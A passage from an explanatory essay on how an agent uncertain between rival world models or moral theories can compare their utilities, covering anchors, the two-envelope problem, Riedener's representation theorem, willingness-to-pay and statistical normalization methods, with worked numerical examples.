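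Matching the two theories at the current population gives the most reasonable odds, but the current population changes. Suppose the agent's credence in average utilitarianism is 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With 6 billion people, it needs odds of 2 to 1 to reject the policy, so it accepts. Once there are 24 billion people and it matches the theories again at that size, odds of 1 to 2 are enough to prefer the smaller and happier population, so it regrets the change. To avoid this, the agent has to fix one population size for the matching, but neither theory specifies which.

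MacAskill and colleagues reach the same impasse when they try to set the scale by a trivial choice, between drinking a cup of tea and carrying on writing. The value of the tea doesn't depend on population size under total utilitarianism, but it shrinks as the population grows under average utilitarianism. Hedden objects more generally that, whatever exchange rate we choose, average utilitarianism will determine the verdict in cases with small population increases and total utilitarianism in cases with large ones. Hedden finds this pattern natural enough, but sees nothing in either theory that determines where the changeover should come.

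### Two elephants and a human

Changing the anchor can reverse a decision even when the numbers are small. Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, imagines that two elephants and a human are about to suffer a temporary pain, and we can spare either the human or the elephants. He assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, an outdated figure kept for the example. Suppose we think it equally likely that every individual counts the same and that individuals count in proportion to their number of neurons.

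| | Individuals count equally | Neurons determine weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two elephants | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| | | | |
| Human | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Two elephants, fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we fix the value of sparing the human, the elephants are worth 5/4 as much and we should help them. If we fix the value of sparing the elephants instead, the human is worth 5/4 as much. The preferences in each column are the same in both halves of the table, and only the anchor has changed. Other numbers also give inconsistent ratios, because $E[X]\,E[1/X]$ is greater than 1 for any positive quantity $X$ that isn't constant, so the expected value of a ratio and the expected value of its inverse are never reciprocals.

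Tomasik compares this with the two-envelope puzzle, in which one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. You choose envelope A. Envelope B contains either twice as much or half as much, with equal probability, so it seems to be worth 1.25 times as much as A on average, and you should switch. But by the same argument, you should then switch back.

*Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans 2025) attributes one version of the mistake to using "the amount in A" as a unit. Suppose the envelopes contain \$50 and \$100. If A has the \$50, you gain \$50 by switching from A, and if A has the \$100, you lose \$50. Measured in units of A, the gain is one unit and the loss is half a unit, because the unit is \$50 when you gain and \$100 when you lose.

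A unit whose value varies can still be safe to use. Ackermans proves that it is safe if we can divide the possibilities into cases so that, within each case, every option has a constant value in that unit, and the unit has the same non-zero expected value in every case. The combined amount in the two envelopes meets this condition. It is \$150 whichever envelope you hold, and each envelope has an expected value of half that amount.

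This solves the puzzle about money because we can measure the other unit in dollars and see that it varies. To apply the condition to the elephants, we'd need to know whether sparing the human has the same value on both views, which is the comparison we lack.

### One utility function and uncertain facts

The reversal goes away if there is only one utility function. In another of Tomasik's examples, we can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. We value pleasure by the number of neurons firing per second in certain regions of the brain. We have studied human brains in detail and know that the human's pleasure is 1 unit, but the elephants' combined pleasure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The expected utility is therefore 1.25 for the elephants and 1 for the human. If we plan to create the human, switching to the elephants gains 0.25 on average, and if we plan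 to create the elephants, switching to the human loses 0.25 on average. The two calculations agree because a neuron firing counts the same whichever possibility is true.

We could not have reached this answer from the ratios alone. Suppose we had studied elephants instead and knew that their combined pleasure was 2, while the human's was equally likely to be 1 or 4. The elephants would still have either twice or half as much pleasure as the human, but the human would now have the higher expected utility, 2.5 against 2. We therefore have to know which quantity is uncertain, and that is an ordinary question of fact under a single utility function.

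It is less obvious whether rival world models are like this. Tomasik's closest case involves the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in its own branch. Suppose the world splits overnight into 1,000 branches of equal measure, the weight that quantum theory gives each branch. We can either do something today that is worth 2 or do something tomorrow that is worth 1 in every branch. Splitting may divide up the world's value, so that each branch counts for a thousandth of its parent, or each branch may count for as much as the parent did. We give each view a credence of one half.

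If we fix the parent's value at 1, waiting until tomorrow is worth either 1 or 1,000, an average of 500.5, while acting today is worth 2. If we instead fix a branch's value at 1, the parent is worth either 1,000 or 1, so acting today is worth either 2,000 or 2, an average of 1,001, while waiting is worth 1,000. The margin in the second calculation is tiny, but the choice of scale greatly changes how confident we must be that branches count in full before we should wait. The threshold is about 0.1% with the parent's value fixed and just over 50% with a branch's value fixed.

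Both views are compatible with the same physics, so they disagree about how to value branches. We can make this a disagreement between world models by replacing the view that splitting divides value with a theory in which only one of the 1,000 results happens. The models then differ over how many worlds there will be tomorrow. Suppose we care about people's experiences and value them equally wherever they occur. Acting today is worth 2 in both models, and waiting is worth 1 if there is one world tomorrow and 1,000 if there are a thousand. If the models are equally likely, waiting has an expected value of 500.5, compared with 2 for acting today. Setting the scale by one of tomorrow's worlds instead of today's gives the same result, because a world's worth of experience has the same value on both days and in both models.

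One could instead stipulate that everything that exists tomorrow has the same total value in both models. That shrinks all values in the many-worlds model by a factor of 1,000. Acting today is then worth 0.002 in the many-worlds model and 2 in the other, an average of 1.001, and waiting is worth 1. This is Tomasik's reversed result divided by 1,000. The physics doesn't rule out this anchor, but it would be an odd choice for someone who cares about individual experiences.

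Uncertainty between rival world models is ordinary factual uncertainty if the agent's utility function already applies to both on the same basis. This holds for an agent that values each happy person equally and is unsure how many people there are, but not for one that arrived at a utility function for each model separately, even if both functions are about happy people.

### Fixing the unit by experience

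Michael St. Jules, in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, argues that comparisons between humans and animals are mostly factual. St. Jules treats the uncertainty as relative to what we experience directly, an idea credited to Derek Shiller and Adam Shriver. We know how bad our own pain is because we feel it. If we found out that the human brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, or that pleasure depends on a different chemical than we had thought, our experiences would matter to us just as much as before. Human welfare therefore keeps its value under every theory, and our uncertainty is about how closely an elephant's experience resembles ours. If this argument is right, only the top half of the elephant table is legitimate, and we should help the elephants.

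St. Jules takes a second example from Holden Karnofsky, who was comparing grants for farmed animals with grants for people. Suppose a chicken's interests are equally likely to count 1% as much as a human's or not at all. If we hold the human's value fixed, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human in expectation, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 humans, but helping 100,000 chickens isn't. If we hold the chicken's value fixed instead, a human is worth either 100 chickens or infinitely many, so helping humans is always better in expectation. St. Jules objects that chickens can't serve as a unit if they may have no value at all. The formula for $k$ has the same weakness. If the large model's gap between the two anchor outcomes is close to zero, dividing by it makes $k$ enormous, and the large model's utilities then determine the result.

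Much of this argument carries over to world models. Scientific theories of consciousness can have incompatible accounts of what exists, and St. Jules doubts that their contents provide a common unit. But they are all attempts to explain the same human experiences, so we can compare them by holding the value of those experiences fixed. St. Jules likens this to learning that ice is water. Someone who valued water would conclude that there was more of it than they had thought, but wouldn't value a glass of water any differently. Rival world models also have to explain the same observations. If the agent values a warm room for how it feels, that feeling could serve as an anchor whatever heat turns out to be.

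One objection is that an alien could reason in the same way. Suppose a human and an alien each think that the other's welfare is equally likely to count for half as much as their own or twice as much. If each fixes the unit by the experience of their own kind, each concludes that one member of the other's kind is worth 1.25 of their own. If each could rescue one stranger, the human would choose an alien and the alien would choose a human, even though their situations are symmetrical.

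St. Jules accepts that the method could lead to disagreements that nobody can resolve, but considers them no worse than other disagreements about what matters. The two parties also have different evidence, since each knows only one kind of experience firsthand.

In a harder version of the objection, someone has lost all memory of pleasure and pain and has no reason to favour either species. They would accept a penny to commit themselves to helping a human. But they can predict that once they have experiences again, whatever those are like, they will use them to fix the unit and come to favour the alien. They will then pay two pennies to change the commitment, for a net loss of one penny.

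One reply is that learning what human experience is like should change their beliefs about the alien. Suppose experience has only two possible levels, 1 and 2, and the species differ. Finding out that the human level is 2 then means that the alien level is 1. The alien can't be equally likely to have half or double the human level, whatever that level turns out to be, unless the alien's possible range is wider to begin with or the levels go on without end. This reply works only if feeling a pain can reveal how bad it is on some absolute scale. If no such scale exists, the experience can't provide that evidence, and setting human welfare at 1 is a stipulation.

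An agent with two world models is in a better position than the human and the alien. It wants to value one set of experiences under two accounts of the world, so there is no second party choosing its own anchors. Hedden, who rejects comparisons between moral theories, allows that shared biology may support comparisons between people. For example, two patients who have the same painful procedure and show similar brain activity probably suffer about equally. A single agent considering the same sensation under two models shares even more across the two cases than the patients do.

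The agent may still have too many anchors. St. Jules points out that a person can think it equally likely that a certain pain matters twice as much as a certain unfulfilled preference or half as much. If we fix the value of the pain, the preference is worth 1.25 pains in expectation, and if we fix the value of the preference, the pain is worth 1.25 preferences. St. Jules suggests calculating separately for each reference point and then combining the results by a method that needs no common unit, unless we know enough about how the reference points compare to average the results. The agent with the friend and the garden is in a similar position, since it knows both well.

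St. Jules also finds the argument less compelling when realists and illusionists disagree about consciousness, because value may rest on fundamentally different things in the two views. Illusionists hold that experience lacks some of the features it seems to have, so the dispute is partly about what the world contains. If a new model gives a different account of what experience is, experience can no longer serve as a neutral anchor for the scale.

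### A scale common to every theory

MacAskill and colleagues think anchors fail to explain why a comparison between theories is true. By analogy with mass, they propose that all theories already share a universal scale. It makes sense to ask whether one physical theory assigns an object more mass than another theory does, but philosophers disagree about what mass is. Comparativists think the basic facts are relations, such as one object being heavier than another, so doubling the mass of everything would change nothing. Absolutists think each object has its own amount of mass, so doubling the mass of everything would result in a different world.

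MacAskill and colleagues adapt the philosopher Brent Mundy's absolutist account of mass. In their view, each option has a definite amount of choice-worthiness. Two theories can then have the same ratios between all their value differences while one assigns twice as much value as the other, which makes it an "amplified" version of the other. The numbers on different theories are comparable because they measure amounts of the same property.

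This would make exchange rates meaningful, but we'd still have to find them. MacAskill and colleagues recommend spreading credence over differently scaled versions of each theory, guided by intuitions, theoretical arguments and a preference for changing one's beliefs as little as possible. For example, they think we should give very little credence to a version of prioritarianism on which a year of life for someone in a rich country is worth a million times as much as on utilitarianism.

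Spreading credence over exchange rates can bring back the two-envelopes problem. Suppose the agent in the four-policy example thinks that $k$ is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01. In the small model's units, D's advantage over B in the large model is either 800 or 8, an average of 404, and B's advantage in the small model is 10. The agent should choose B if its credence in the small model is above about 0.976. In the large model's units, B's advantage is either 10 or 1,000, an average of 505, and D's is 800, so the threshold falls to about 0.613. If a universal scale exists, the agent could choose between the policies by using its credences about how much value each model assigns on that scale. But a probability distribution for $k$ alone doesn't provide those credences.

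MacAskill and colleagues discuss two objections from Tarsney. First, an agent might give some credence to theories that don't involve absolute amounts of choice-worthiness. They reply that their account applies only if absolutism is correct, and concede that theories built on comparativism may not be comparable with the rest. Second, Tarsney asked whether two people could have the same credences in the same theories, except that every theory is scaled up for one of them. Each would then have to choose among infinitely many scales, with almost no chance of picking the right one. MacAskill and colleagues accept that such cases are possible, but reply that the amounts of value that really exist help determine which scale a person's beliefs are about. This seems to assume a lot about the world, though scaling every theory by the same factor wouldn't change the person's choices.

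The view is harder to apply to an agent's own preferences. MacAskill and colleagues assume moral realism, meaning that there are moral facts that theories can get right or wrong. If a utility function only represents what an agent prefers, no such facts fix its scale. The agent could define its utility by a real quantity found in both models, such as the intensity of pain, but it would then have one utility function and be unsure only about the facts.

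Even a universal scale is of limited use for a theory that only ranks options. Such a theory doesn't measure how much better one option is than another, so no anchor can give an exchange rate. Carr calls the lack of a common unit the "easy problem" and devotes *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* to these purely ordinal theories. Carr doubts that many plausible theories are like this. A purely ordinal theory could rank giving \$5,000 to a malaria charity above giving \$4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't represent the second drop as bigger than the first. A more believable theory would treat the bombing as far worse without assigning exact numbers.

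Carr represents such theories with a range of utilities instead of a single number. Suppose the large model implies only that D's advantage over B is between 2 and 20 times the value of the friend's recovery, which the agent has set at 2 small-model units. D's advantage in the large model is then between 4 and 40 units, while B's advantage in the small model is 10. B is better at every point in the range if the agent's credence in the small model is above 0.8, and D is better at every point if it is below about 0.29. Between these credences the comparison is indeterminate. If the large model gave only a ranking, the range would have no limits. Carr notes that the available decision rules would then generally forbid only options that are no better than some alternative on any view and worse on at least one, which here means A and C.

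Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks the problem is that moral theories lack a non-arbitrary exchange rate, not that they lack a universal scale. National currencies have exchange rates without any overarching currency. Giving a unit of average happiness the same value as a unit of total happiness makes average utilitarianism count for almost nothing, and Gustafsson finds any other rate arbitrary and even less plausible.

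The closest thing to a trade between the utilities of two world models is a choice an agent makes while unsure which model is right, when it accepts a loss under one for a gain under the other. Nobody trades the units directly, so they have no exchange rate of the kind currencies have. Money can serve as a common measure only if a given sum is worth the same in both models.

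## Reading the exchange rate from the agent's own preferences

An agent that would accept a loss under one model for a gain under the other already has an implicit exchange rate. Suppose the agent in the four-policy example treats the two models as equally likely, and we offer it a choice between B and a lottery that yields D with probability $q$ and C otherwise. In the small model, B is better by 10, because C and D are both worth 0. In the large model, B and C are both worth 100 and D is worth 800 more, so the lottery is better by $800q$. If the agent is indifferent when $q = 1/4$, it values 10 small-model units the same as 200 large-model units, so $k = 1/20$.

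This method requires the agent to have preferences over gambles whose prizes depend on which model is true. Those preferences must be coherent enough that different gambles imply the same exchange rate. The two models don't need to have any outcome in common.

### Riedener's theorem

Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, sets out conditions that guarantee a single rate. The book is about people who are unsure which axiology, or theory of moral value, is true. A prospect in Riedener's framework gives a probability to every pair of a theory and an outcome, so it specifies both how likely each theory is and what would happen if that theory were true. The person's ranking of prospects, in light of this uncertainty, has to satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms:

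- Transitivity: if $a$ is at least as good as $b$, and $b$ is at least as good as $c$, then $a$ is at least as good as $c$.
- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Independence: if $a$ is better than $b$, then a chance of $a$ is better than the same chance of $b$, provided the two lotteries are otherwise identical.
- Continuity: if $a$ is better than $b$ and $b$ is better than $c$, then some lottery between $a$ and $c$ is better than $b$, and some other lottery between them is worse.

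Each theory's own ranking has to satisfy the same axioms. A Pareto condition also applies to prospects that give the theories the same probabilities. If every theory with nonzero probability ranks two prospects as equally good, they are equally good overall. If every such theory ranks one at least as high as the other, and at least one ranks it higher, it is better overall.

Given all this, there is a utility $u(i,x)$ for each outcome $x$ under each theory $i$, and one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its value of

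$$\sum_{i,x} a(i,x)\,u(i,x)$$

is at least as high, where $a(i,x)$ is the probability that prospect $a$ gives to the pair. The same $u$ also represents each theory's own ranking.

For two world models, the axioms alone would give a utility to every pair of a model and a state. The Pareto condition then makes those utilities match the agent's original ones, except for their unit and zero, so that $u(i,x) = s_i U_i(x) + t_i$ with $s_i$ positive. The ratio $s_2/s_1$ is the exchange rate $k$. We can still rescale all the utilities together, but rescaling one model's utilities alone would change which gambles the agent prefers. The agent's preferences fix the constants $t_i$ in the same way, because they also rank prospects that give the models different probabilities. Fixing these constants would help an agent whose choice of policy is evidence about which model is true.

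The theorem comes from state-dependent utility theory, which decision theorists developed to address a problem in Leonard Savage's 1954 framework. In that framework, an act assigns an outcome to each state of nature, and each outcome has the same utility in every state. A hike is worse in the rain, so "hiking in the rain" has to be a separate outcome. But Savage also required the agent to have preferences over acts that lead to any outcome in any state, including hiking in the rain on a sunny day. State-dependent theory avoids this by assigning utilities to pairs of states and outcomes. Riedener treats the rival theories as the states and builds on results by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler.

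Riedener's framework extends easily from theories to world models. The theories all rank the same list of outcomes, so the framework has to include odd prospects, such as a demon's button that benefits a person if one theory is true and an animal if another is. Such prospects are normal with rival world models, since every policy leads to small-model states if the small model is true and to large-model states otherwise. The theorem needs only a finite list of pairs, and each model can contribute its own states. Comparisons between prospects with different odds on the models remain strange, because nobody can choose how likely the large model is.

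One can resist the axioms. Suppose the models are equally likely and already share a scale. One policy is worth 31 if the large model is true and nothing otherwise, and another is worth 30 if the small model is true and nothing otherwise. A cautious agent might average the square roots of the two models' expected utilities, which gives about 2.8 for the first policy and slightly less for the second. But tossing a coin between the policies has an expected utility of 15.5 in one model and 15 in the other, so it scores about 3.9. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to either policy, which violates Independence. Riedener takes this as a reason to doubt such caution, but admits that one could instead take the caution as a reason to doubt Independence.

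Completeness is the least plausible of the four. Riedener proves a similar theorem without it, using a set of utility functions instead of one. One prospect then counts as better than another only if it is better according to every function in the set. Suppose that at even odds our agent clearly prefers the lottery when $q$ is 1/2, clearly prefers B when $q$ is 1/8, and has no view in between. Then $k$ is between 1/40 and 1/10. The agent should choose B over D if its credence in the small model is above about 0.89, and D over B if it is below about 0.67. Between those values the choice is indeterminate, as with Carr's ranges of utilities.

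Andrew Sepielli objected that defining comparisons by such preferences just assumes that one should maximize expected value. Riedener replies that the argument rests on the axioms, which are open to dispute. Once we accept them, the definition adds only that any constant weight a theory receives beyond its probability counts as part of its scale.

### Credence multiplied by scale

The prospects in the theorem come with stated probabilities for the theories, but real choices don't. As the example of the two donors showed, we can infer from an agent's choices only the total weight it gives each model, which is its credence in the model multiplied by the model's scale.

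Take an agent with even credences that has divided the large model's utilities by 100. A policy worth $v_1$ in the small model and $v_2$ in the large one gets a total of $v_1/2 + v_2/200$. Another agent uses the raw numbers but has a credence of 100/101 in the small model, and its total is

$$\tfrac{100}{101}v_1 + \tfrac{1}{101}v_2 = \tfrac{200}{101}\left(\tfrac{v_1}{2} + \tfrac{v_2}{200}\right).$$

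Every total is 200/101 times the first agent's, so the two agents rank all policies alike. The same goes for any agent whose odds on the small model are $100k$:

| Exchange rate $k$ | Credence in the small model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 |
| 1/10 | 0.909 |
| 1/100 | 0.5 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.091 |

All four agents choose B, though one is almost sure of the small model and another thinks it probably false.

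Watching them learn wouldn't help us tell them apart. If they all observe something ten times as likely under the large model as under the small one, each one's odds on the small model fall by a factor of ten, and all four switch to D together. If we asked them beforehand how likely the observation was, they would give different answers, but those answers would report their beliefs, not a choice between policies.

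One could give each model a single weight, without separating its credence from how much its outcomes matter. Riedener calls this view Weighted Value Maximisation and proves a theorem for it, but prefers to separate the two factors where possible. A very low weight on the large model might come from a credence that ignores the evidence or from an odd view of how much its outcomes matter, and we would criticize the two differently.

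### Separating the two factors

Riedener separates credences from scale by asking for two sets of judgments. In the first, the person imagines that God picked the true theory with a random device whose probabilities are known. These judgments depend only on scale, because the probabilities are given. In the second, the person judges with the credences they really have. A consistency axiom links the two sets, so any remaining difference between them comes from the credences.

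In the four-policy example, indifference at $q = 1/4$ under imagined even odds gave $k = 1/20$. Suppose that, with its real credences, the agent is indifferent between B and D themselves. Then $10p = 40(1-p)$, so $p$, its credence in the small model, is 0.8.

Riedener supposes that becoming vegan would raise animal welfare by some amount and lower human welfare by 60% of that amount. Animal welfare counts as much as human welfare on the first theory and half as much on the second. When you imagine that the theories are equally likely, you judge causing a person's death to be equally bad whether it happens if the first is true or if the second is true, so human welfare has the same value on both. With your real credences, you think that risking two deaths if the first theory is true is as bad as risking one if the second is true, so your credence in the first theory is 1/3. Becoming vegan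 is worth $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ on the first theory and $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$ on the second, for an expected value of 1/15. So you should become vegan, even though you think it more likely that this makes things worse.

An agent that calculates its credences from an explicit prior and a record of its observations can look up $p$ and infer $k$ from its choices. Riedener doubts that people can get good enough numbers for this by introspection, since assigning them soon feels arbitrary.

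Riedener suggests that ordinary norms for beliefs also restrict the exchange rate. Under these norms, other things being equal, people should prefer simpler sets of beliefs, change their minds as little as the evidence allows, and prefer beliefs that support one another. Someone who has only valued pleasure and then finds reasons to value beauty too should leave the value of pleasure where it was. A believer in the small model who meets evidence for the large one could likewise keep the value of familiar things fixed, which amounts to choosing an anchor and giving a reason for it.

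The norms can conflict. In one of Riedener's cases, holding the value of kindness fixed between two theories makes breaking promises enormously important on the second. Scaling the whole second theory down may then be a smaller change of mind. The same reasoning would be a poor basis for scaling down a world model that merely contains more people, since an agent that didn't know about them hasn't misjudged what a person is worth. The exchange rate also depends on what one believed before, so two people with the same evidence could reasonably end up with different rates.

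### Prices in utility and in dollars

Asking what someone would give up to change the outcome looks like a more practical way to find the rate. Armstrong uses this idea in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* to interpret several normalizations. Imagine a player for each utility function who can give up some utility to switch from one outcome to another. We divide each player's utilities by the most they would give up. Normalizing by range uses the amount they would give up to take control of every decision from a nemesis who wants the exact opposite. The mean-max method uses the amount they would give up to take control from a process that picks at random. The mean difference uses the average amount they would give up to move from the worse to the better of two randomly drawn outcomes. Armstrong couldn't fit variance into this scheme, because it depends on squared utilities, and notes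 that the players would have an incentive to lie about how much they would give up.

However, each player gives up utility in their own units. In the four-policy example, the small model's player would give up as much as 10 units to move from the worst policy to the best, and the large model's player as much as 900. Treating these amounts as equal is a stipulation that isn't based on the agent's own preferences between the models. When one reader asked what "paying utility" means, another answered that it means accepting something bad outside the game to get a better result within it, and that people often express the price in dollars.

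A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed giving \$1 the same value in every theory. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.01 units in the small model and 2 in the large one. B's advantage of 10 is then worth \$1,000 if the small model is true, and D's advantage of 800 is worth \$400 if the large model is true. The agent should therefore choose B if its credence in the small model is above about 0.29. The commenter's main argument was that most real decisions concern small changes from where we are now. Normalizing by range makes behaviour depend on remote possibilities, such as the worst policy anyone could follow.

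The commenter also saw the main danger, which is a theory in which money has almost no value. If a dollar were worth only 0.00002 units in the large model, D's advantage would be worth \$40 million. The commenter suggested using a broad basket of resources, such as a small share of everything one owns. The commenter was less worried about giving great weight to a theory with nothing to gain from resources, since following it would hopefully not require any. This does little to help in the four-policy example, where following the large model means choosing D and giving up 10 units in the small model, whether or not any money changes hands.

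Someone replied that a dollar's value reflects only the current slope of a utility function, so two functions that are almost the same overall could get very different weights. The commenter answered that diminishing returns tie the local slope to the overall shape, especially for someone who can gamble, but then noticed that they also create a problem. Suppose that under each of two theories, the value of money spent on its aims is the logarithm of the amount. The value of an extra dollar is then one divided by the amount already spent, and equalizing this value across the theories gives each a weight proportional to its current spending. If each starts with \$50 and their credences are 0.6 and 0.4, the best split of the \$100 is 60 to 40. Recalculating the dollar's value and dividing the money again changes the split to about 69 to 31, then 77 to 23, and the less likely theory's share keeps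 shrinking towards zero. The commenter concluded that the rule might still suit the task of learning someone's values, but not moral uncertainty. Fixing the dollar's value once would prevent the repeated shifts, but the result would depend on how the money was divided at that time.

A further difficulty with world models is that a dollar may do far more good in the large model, because actions there have larger effects. If a dollar helps one person in the small model and a million in the large one, the rule gives helping the million the same value as helping the one. An agent that values every person equally and follows the rule would ignore a difference in stakes that it believes is real.

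### Does the agent have these preferences?

This approach assumes that the agent has preferences to read. Hedden reports having "few if any brute intuitions" about what is better under moral uncertainty, and suspects that most people are the same. Riedener is more optimistic, because many people who aren't sure that equality has value would still prefer an equal distribution of welfare to a grossly unequal one with slightly more welfare in total. Riedener adds that where we have no firm judgment, there may be no fact of the matter.

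Extreme cases are easy to judge but constrain the exchange rate only loosely. Riedener imagines being 99% sure that only pleasure matters and 1% sure that only beauty does, and having to choose between saving a small sketch by Paul Klee and sparing a million people lives of torture. Hardly anyone would save the sketch. Suppose our agent is confident that it should choose B if it is 99.9% sure of the small model, and D if it is 99% sure of the large one. Then $k$ must be below about 12.5 and above about 0.00013, a range that spans a factor of nearly 100,000. At even credences, the choice depends on whether $k$ is above or below 0.0125, which is well inside that range.

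An agent that has always cared about the same thing, such as the warmth of a room, can handle the harder gambles too. It can ask whether it would rather risk a cold night under one theory of heat or another, and it will probably see no difference. But an agent asked to weigh a familiar loss against states that its old model couldn't describe may have no inclination either way. It can still adopt a rule and answer by it, but then the exchange rate we infer from its answers only reflects that rule.

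An agent that invents its answers can still check them against each other. Suppose it says that, at even odds, it is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives D with probability 1/4 and C otherwise. It also says that it would be indifferent between B and D if the odds on the small model were 9 to 1. The first answer implies $k = 0.05$ and the second implies $k \approx 0.11$, so the agent has to revise at least one of them, though the theorem doesn't determine which.

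## Normalizing by range, mean or variance

An agent with no settled preferences between such gambles can still get an exchange rate from the utilities it already has. It rescales its utility functions so that some statistic, such as the difference in utility between the best and worst policies, is the same for all of them. The models must share policies, but they don't need to share outcomes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues develop these methods for moral theories in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* and judge each method by the principle of equal say. For world models, this principle means that models given equal credence should have equal influence on the decision. Before using any of these methods, the agent has to decide which policies to include, how to weight them, and whether to repeat the calculation for each new decision.

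### Which policies to include

We'll use "normalization set" to mean the options or policies over which the agent measures the statistic, together with their weights. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong includes every deterministic policy the agent could follow. The agent could use states instead, but then outcomes it can't influence would affect the scale.

For example, the small model's states might range in value from 0 to 10 and the large model's from 0 to 90,000, with no policy having any real chance of bringing about the state worth 90,000. Equalizing the range over states sets $k$ to 10/90,000, and the agent should then choose B over D at any credence in the small model above about 0.009. If the agent instead equalizes the range over policies, the 90,000 state has almost no effect and the threshold is about 0.47.

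A reader of Armstrong's more formal post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, worried about this kind of case, where someone could rig the comparison by adding impossible outcomes that the favoured theory ranks as nearly neutral and its rival ranks as extremely good or bad. The same reader also saw an argument on the other side, that an agent that doesn't yet know what is achievable may want a rule that never leaves every theory worse off in expectation, and such a rule can't change the scale depending on what turns out to be achievable.

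Rival world models also disagree about what is impossible, which is another reason to use policies. Armstrong's formal post allows the set of options to differ from the set of policies, to accommodate moral considerations other than expected consequences. An agent that only has a utility function for each world model doesn't need a separate set of options.

Normalizing over policies hides how much power the agent has in each model. In one model, moving from the worst policy to the best might turn certain disaster into certain success. In another, it might raise the chance of success by one in a billion. If the agent equalizes the range over policies, it treats these two improvements as equally large. If it equalized the gap between disaster and success instead, the second improvement would be worth a billionth of the first.

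### How much weight each policy gets

All the methods below except range depend on how much weight each policy gets. Armstrong tentatively suggests basing the weights on each policy's complexity, and otherwise uses equal weights if the number of policies is finite.

With equal weights, the result depends on how finely the agent divides up its options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options, which one theory values at 18, 16, 6 and 0 and another at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. If the agent splits the fourth option into two with no morally relevant difference between them, like flicking a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the theories need rescaling.

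A measure solves this by giving each option a weight, which is its share of the whole space of possibilities. The two new options split the old one's weight of 1/4 in any proportion, and both variances stay at 54. This settles how to split a weight, but the agent still has to choose the initial weights.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to use the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it starts from before it has any evidence. They also consider its current credences about the options, but these change whenever the agent learns something or makes a decision, so the exchange rate between two theories would keep changing too. The fundamental prior is just a psychological fact about the agent if probabilities are purely subjective, but if there are objective standards for probabilities, they at least restrict what it can be. An agent that stores an explicit prior can look it up, but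 a person would have to guess.

The need for a single prior is a problem when comparing utilities between people, who have different priors, but not when an agent compares its own world models, because the agent has only one prior.

A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a very different set of weights. The agent would pick a theory at random and use the policy that theory prefers, so policies that no theory favours would get no weight. Commenters also pointed out that going through every policy is often impossible, and that someone who controls how the policies are listed might be able to exploit the result. A random sample of policies is enough to estimate a mean or a variance, but it can easily miss the best and worst policies, which determine the range.

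### One decision or all of them

A narrow method normalizes separately for each decision, over the options available in it, while a broad method normalizes once for all the decisions the agent might face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' broad version uses the expected range, variance or other statistic across those decisions, weighted by the agent's prior probability of facing each. Sepielli had suggested normalizing over all conceivable options together, but on many moral views the value of an option depends on what else is available, so an option considered outside a particular decision may have no single value.

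For example, an agent might be equally likely to face two decisions. One is between A, B, C and D. The other is between E, which is better by 30 in the small model, and F, which is better by 100 in the large one. The ranges of the two decisions are 10 and 30 in the small model, an average of 20, and 900 and 100 in the large model, an average of 500. Equalizing the expected ranges gives $k = 20/500 = 0.04$.

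| | B beats D above a credence of | E beats F above a credence of |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 0.471 | 0.5 |
| Broad range | 0.762 | 0.118 |

With equal credence in each model, the broad method selects D in the first decision and E in the second, so each model determines the choice where its stakes are higher than usual. The narrow method selects B in the first decision and gives a tie in the second. When a decision has only two options, the narrow method's result depends only on the total credence in the models that favor each option.

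Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad form mainly because it can treat some decisions as more important than others to a given theory. Whether to lie, for example, might matter far more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian. They also prove that every narrow method can lead to cycles, in which the agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The broad form is much harder to use because the agent has to know roughly where an option falls among all the options it might ever face, and people will often have very little idea. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this difficulty because they want a standard for which choice is correct, and they leave open what procedure people should follow in practice.

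In a book published the same year, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively choose the narrow form because they think it gives people more guidance, even though two of the book's three authors also worked on the article. In reply to the point about stakes, they argue that if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about whether a decision matters more under one than under the other. This is true, but it doesn't justify ignoring comparisons within a theory. In the example, E's advantage in the small model is three times B's, whatever the exchange rate, and the narrow method ignores that.

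Broad and narrow methods are less distinct for an agent that chooses whole policies. A policy covers every decision the agent might face, so normalizing once over policies at the start has much the same effect as a broad method. If the agent normalizes again over its remaining policies after every observation, it is effectively using a narrow method.

Rival world models also cause a problem for the broad form that moral theories usually don't. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree about which decisions a person is likely to face, but a decision that comes up daily under one world model may never arise under another. If the agent weights decisions by each model's own probabilities, it measures the two models over different sets of decisions. If it weights them by a single average of those probabilities, each model's scale depends partly on decisions that could never occur if that model were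 true. The first option seems better for giving the models equal say, since a model can only influence decisions that arise, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' method assumes a common set of decisions.

### Six methods

Let $V(\pi)$ be a model's expected utility for policy $\pi$, and let $q(\pi)$ be the policy's weight. The weights add up to 1. The mean is $\mu = \sum_\pi q(\pi)V(\pi)$, and $m$ is the weighted median. Each method equalizes one of these statistics across the models:

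| Method | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Range | $\max V - \min V$ |
| Max-mean | $\max V - \mu$ |
| Mean-min | $\mu - \min V$ |
| Variance | $\sum_\pi q(\pi)\,(V(\pi)-\mu)^2$ |
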